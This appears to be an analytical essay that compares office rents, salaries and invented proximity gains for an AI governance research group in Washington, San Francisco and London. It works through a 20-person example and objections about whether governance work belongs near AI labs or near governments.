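Office rent makes little difference to the choice between Washington and San Francisco. The average asking rent in Washington was $59.58 per square foot a year, according to CBRE's *Washington D.C. Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield's *San Francisco Office MarketBeat* (2026) gives $72.68 for San Francisco in the following quarter. Assuming 150 square feet per person, a 20-person group would pay about $179,000 a year in Washington and $218,000 in San Francisco, a difference of about a quarter of one researcher's salary.

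The choice of neighborhood can affect rent more than the choice of city. Space on Capitol Hill averages $81.02, which would add about $64,000 to the Washington group's rent. The area around OpenAI's offices is the most expensive in San Francisco, at $111.93 according to CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026), and renting there would add nearly $120,000.

For London, Knight Frank's *London Office Market Report Q2 2026* (2026) lists the best space at £97.50 in King's Cross and Euston and £95 in Victoria, near Westminster. An office near Google DeepMind therefore costs about the same as one near the government. The King's Cross figure rose after Anthropic leased about 158,000 square feet in the area and OpenAI about 90,000, so AI developers may soon have much more to offer a London group. These rents are for top buildings rather than averages, which makes London look more expensive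 than it is, but British rents normally exclude property taxes and service charges, which the American figures largely include.

Pay matters more, and at GovAI it is higher in Washington than in London. Its Research Fellows typically earn £84,000 to £103,500 in London and $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington. At $1.30 to the pound, the rate GovAI uses for its staff benefits, the midpoints are about $122,000 and $152,000. The gap is about half as large for the more junior Research Scholars, who typically earn £75,000 to £95,000 in London and $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington.

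GovAI pays more in the Bay Area but doesn't publish how much. Federal pay gives a rough guide. Federal employees receive a local supplement of 46.34% around San Francisco (OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026)) and 33.94% around Washington (OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026)), so the same grade pays about 9% more in San Francisco. Adding 9% to GovAI's Washington midpoint gives a Bay Area estimate of $166,000.

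| Per researcher per year | Washington | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $9,000 | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Pay | $152,000 | $166,000 | $122,000 |
| Total | $161,000 | $177,000 | $141,000 |

These totals leave out payroll taxes and benefits, and would be far too low for a San Francisco group that needed engineers. METR (2026) offered $285,548 to $428,581 for an infrastructure engineer in Berkeley, and aims to match Bay Area technology pay, excluding shares. A group would therefore have to pay high salaries to benefit from much of San Francisco's advantage in technical talent. Governance researchers with technical skills seem to cost much less. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a technical governance researcher job at $120,000 to $200,000.

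Rents may affect the comparison slightly. Workplace Insight's *AI firms and flexible office operators drive global demand* reports that the cost of top offices rose by 7.7% in San Francisco and 4% in Washington in a single quarter. But even if San Francisco's average rent doubled, the extra $11,000 per person would be smaller than the estimated difference in pay.

### A worked example with 20 people

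A hypothetical group has ten people advising Congress, six analyzing developers' safety frameworks and four forecasting AI progress. The next table lists invented gains in thousands of dollars per researcher per year, first from living near officials and then from living near developers. A researcher gains $90,000 from living near their main audience, whether that is Congress or the labs, so the numbers don't favor either side from the start.

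| | Washington | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to Congress | 90 + 5 | 10 + 10 | 10 + 5 |
| Safety-framework analysis | 20 + 10 | 10 + 90 | 20 + 40 |
| Forecasting | 10 + 10 | 0 + 30 | 10 + 15 |
| Local talent | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The work gains 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.5 in Washington, and talent adds 10, for a total of 70.5. Only differences between cities matter, so we subtract each city's cost above London's, which is 20 for Washington and 36 for San Francisco. This leaves Washington with 50.5 per person, or $1.01 million for the group, compared with $910,000 for London and $600,000 for San Francisco.

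Washington's lead over London could easily reverse. Renting in one of Washington's top buildings, which average about $100 per square foot, would cost the group some $120,000 more and put London ahead. A group already in London also shouldn't move for $100,000 a year unless it expects to stay a long time. If the move cost $500,000, the group would need five years to recover the money. GovAI's spending on premises rose by far more than $500,000 in the year it changed cities.

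A group could also split between Washington and another city. GovAI's advertisement for a chief of staff in Washington gives some idea of the cost. The person would run the new office, manage hiring there and stand in for leaders who can't be present, for a salary of $148,000 to $205,000. Adding an invented $100,000 for flights and lost time to the midpoint of about $177,000 makes *F* about $277,000 a year.

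Someone who analyzes safety frameworks is worth $64,000 more in San Francisco than in Washington, after costs. A San Francisco office has to recover $277,000, so it pays for itself once five such people work there, and this group has six. Its forecasters would each be worth only $4,000 more in San Francisco, which is too little to affect the decision.

The next table shows how the values change with the group's mix of work. The first column gives the percentages of staff on advice to Congress, safety frameworks and forecasting. The other columns give values for the whole group in thousands of dollars. In the split columns, the advisers stay in Washington and everyone else works in the other city.

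| Shares of work | Washington | San Francisco | London | Washington and San Francisco | Washington and London | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 1,420 | 260 | 710 | 1,279 | 1,313 | Washington |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1,010 | 600 | 910 | 1,133 | 1,183 | Washington and London |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 750 | 920 | 1,090 | 1,129 | 1,143 | Washington and London |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 510 | 1,380 | 1,340 | 1,265 | 1,173 | San Francisco |
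| 10 / 30 / 60 | 410 | 680 | 990 | 565 | 823 | London |

Suppose a group can afford only one office, and the staff who don't advise Congress still divide their time 60 to 40 between frameworks and forecasting. Between Washington and San Francisco, *a* is 81 and *b* is 40, so Washington is the better choice when more than 33% of the staff advise Congress, or at least seven people out of 20. Between Washington and London, the threshold is 45%.

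London has both officials and a leading developer, but it does well in this example mostly because its researchers cost less. If a London group had to pay Washington salaries, the best option in each row would no longer include London. The split between Washington and San Francisco would be best in the second and third rows, and San Francisco alone would be best in the last. A group that can hire equally good people in London does save money, but people who know Congress well are probably scarcer there.

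The studies of travel give some reason to think that visits and calls can replace part of what an office provides. If visits and calls replaced half of every gain from being near officials and developers, the answer would also change, and London would beat Washington by $200,000 for the original group. The better remote contact works, the more a group should choose its city for talent and cost.

The model is unrealistic in at least two important ways. In it, the tenth adviser in Washington gains as much as the first, but the first one or two probably make contacts that the others can use. This is a reason to consider a few remote staff before a full second office. GovAI gives each remote employee about $6,000 a year for a desk in a shared workspace, and one person studying frameworks in San Francisco doesn't need a chief of staff. The shares of work are also fixed in the model but may drift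 toward the local audience in practice, so a group should use the shares it wants rather than its current ones.

### Whether the clusters in capitals weaken the case for the labs

Governance groups are only partly clustered in capitals, which limits how much their locations weaken the case for putting AI safety work near the labs. Fewer than half of the 21 groups counted earlier have their main base in Washington, London or Brussels. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, has its technical governance team in Berkeley. In a job advertisement, MIRI lists both policymakers and AI company employees as the target audience for much of that team's work. METR, also in Berkeley, makes the not implausible claim in its recruiting material that its connections to labs, governments and academia are good enough for others to use its findings quickly.

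The case for working near labs is usually about people who need models, unpublished knowledge and engineers. Even if every governance group were in a capital, that would be almost no evidence about where those people should work. It would refute the claim that all AI safety work belongs near developers, since one clear exception is enough, but few people would defend that claim. The groups' addresses are weak evidence about *O*<sub>k</sub> and *D*<sub>k</sub> for legislative advice, and they aren't evidence about *D*<sub>k</sub> for a researcher who runs experiments on an unreleased model.

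So the clusters can narrow the case for being near labs without refuting it. How much they narrow it depends on how many researchers write mainly for officials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city wants to attract 100 safety researchers, of whom 25 work on governance and 15 of those write mainly for officials. A funder who insisted that all 100 live in Berkeley would be wrong about those 15 but could still be right about the other 85. Those 85 would include most of the governance researchers who depend on facts from inside companies.

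There is a little evidence against the technical part of the case. It has to come from technical work, so the locations of governance groups don't affect it. In December 2025, the US government's testing center advertised for a research scientist to evaluate AI systems in either Washington or San Francisco, with one salary range for both (NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*). UK AISI hires for similar work in London. METR, by contrast, has a fairly strong preference for technical staff who can come to its Berkeley office, although it doesn't rule out remote work. It may want them near their colleagues rather than near the labs.

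### Mistaken locations, new concentrations and shared cities

Someone who favors being near the labs could object that governance groups may be in the wrong places. They could have followed a funder, copied one another or stayed where their founders lived. A lease and the staff's families can then keep a group in a bad location for years.

This is possible, but some groups have had the chance to learn from experience. GovAI's *Research Scholar (General)*, an older job page from the group's time in Oxford, notes that a slight majority of its scholars had chosen to live outside the UK. GovAI has since changed cities, opened a second office and begun to state a general preference for London or Washington. Both the old page and the current ones include a preference for having people who focus on US federal policy near Washington. GovAI kept that preference after years of working with scattered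 staff, which makes a simple mistake less likely. GovAI could still be wrong, because it has published no comparison of results by location.

The objection also applies to safety groups near the labs, many of which are in Berkeley partly because other safety groups were there first. If current locations are poor evidence of what governance research needs, they are equally poor evidence of what technical research needs. The case for being near labs would then have to rest on reasons such as access to models, rather than on how many people have moved to the Bay Area.

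Another objection is that the governance groups in Washington also form a cluster. They benefit from being near one another, much as safety groups in Berkeley do, so their example might support concentrating the field rather than spreading it out.

It does support some concentration, and the capitals are not evidence that location no longer matters. But researchers can concentrate without being near developers. The case for being near labs depends on what only developers have, and a second cluster in Washington provides none of it. If the model included the benefit of nearby colleagues, a group's best choice would depend on where other groups already are, so a cluster could persist in a city long after its original advantages had gone.

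The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that governance staff should perhaps join technical staff near the labs if the technical staff have good reasons to be there. Governance researchers often need technical help, for example to judge whether a proposed test is feasible, and technical researchers need to know which findings would be useful to a regulator.

In the worked example, Washington beats San Francisco by $410,000 a year for the original group, or about $20,500 per person. San Francisco would be the better choice only if being near its technical researchers were worth more than that to the average member, beyond what technical people in Washington already provide. It easily could be for someone who designs audits or studies model evaluations, but a phone call is probably enough for someone who drafts amendments and needs a technical opinion once a month.

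Governance and technical researchers can also meet outside the Bay Area, for example in London, which has a governance cluster, government testers and growing developer offices. Short visits can also give researchers some of the benefits of living nearby. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's governance team that is remote by default but starts with a week together in Berkeley. MIRI pays for flights and housing that week, so it evidently thinks some time in person is worth the expense.

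Still, the objection is right that splitting a group has a drawback. A technical analyst in San Francisco and a legislative adviser in Washington may never have the conversation they would have had over lunch in a shared office. If losing such conversations cost each of the 20 people just $5,000 a year, *F* would rise to $377,000. The six people analyzing frameworks in San Francisco would gain $384,000, so the second office would barely pay for itself.
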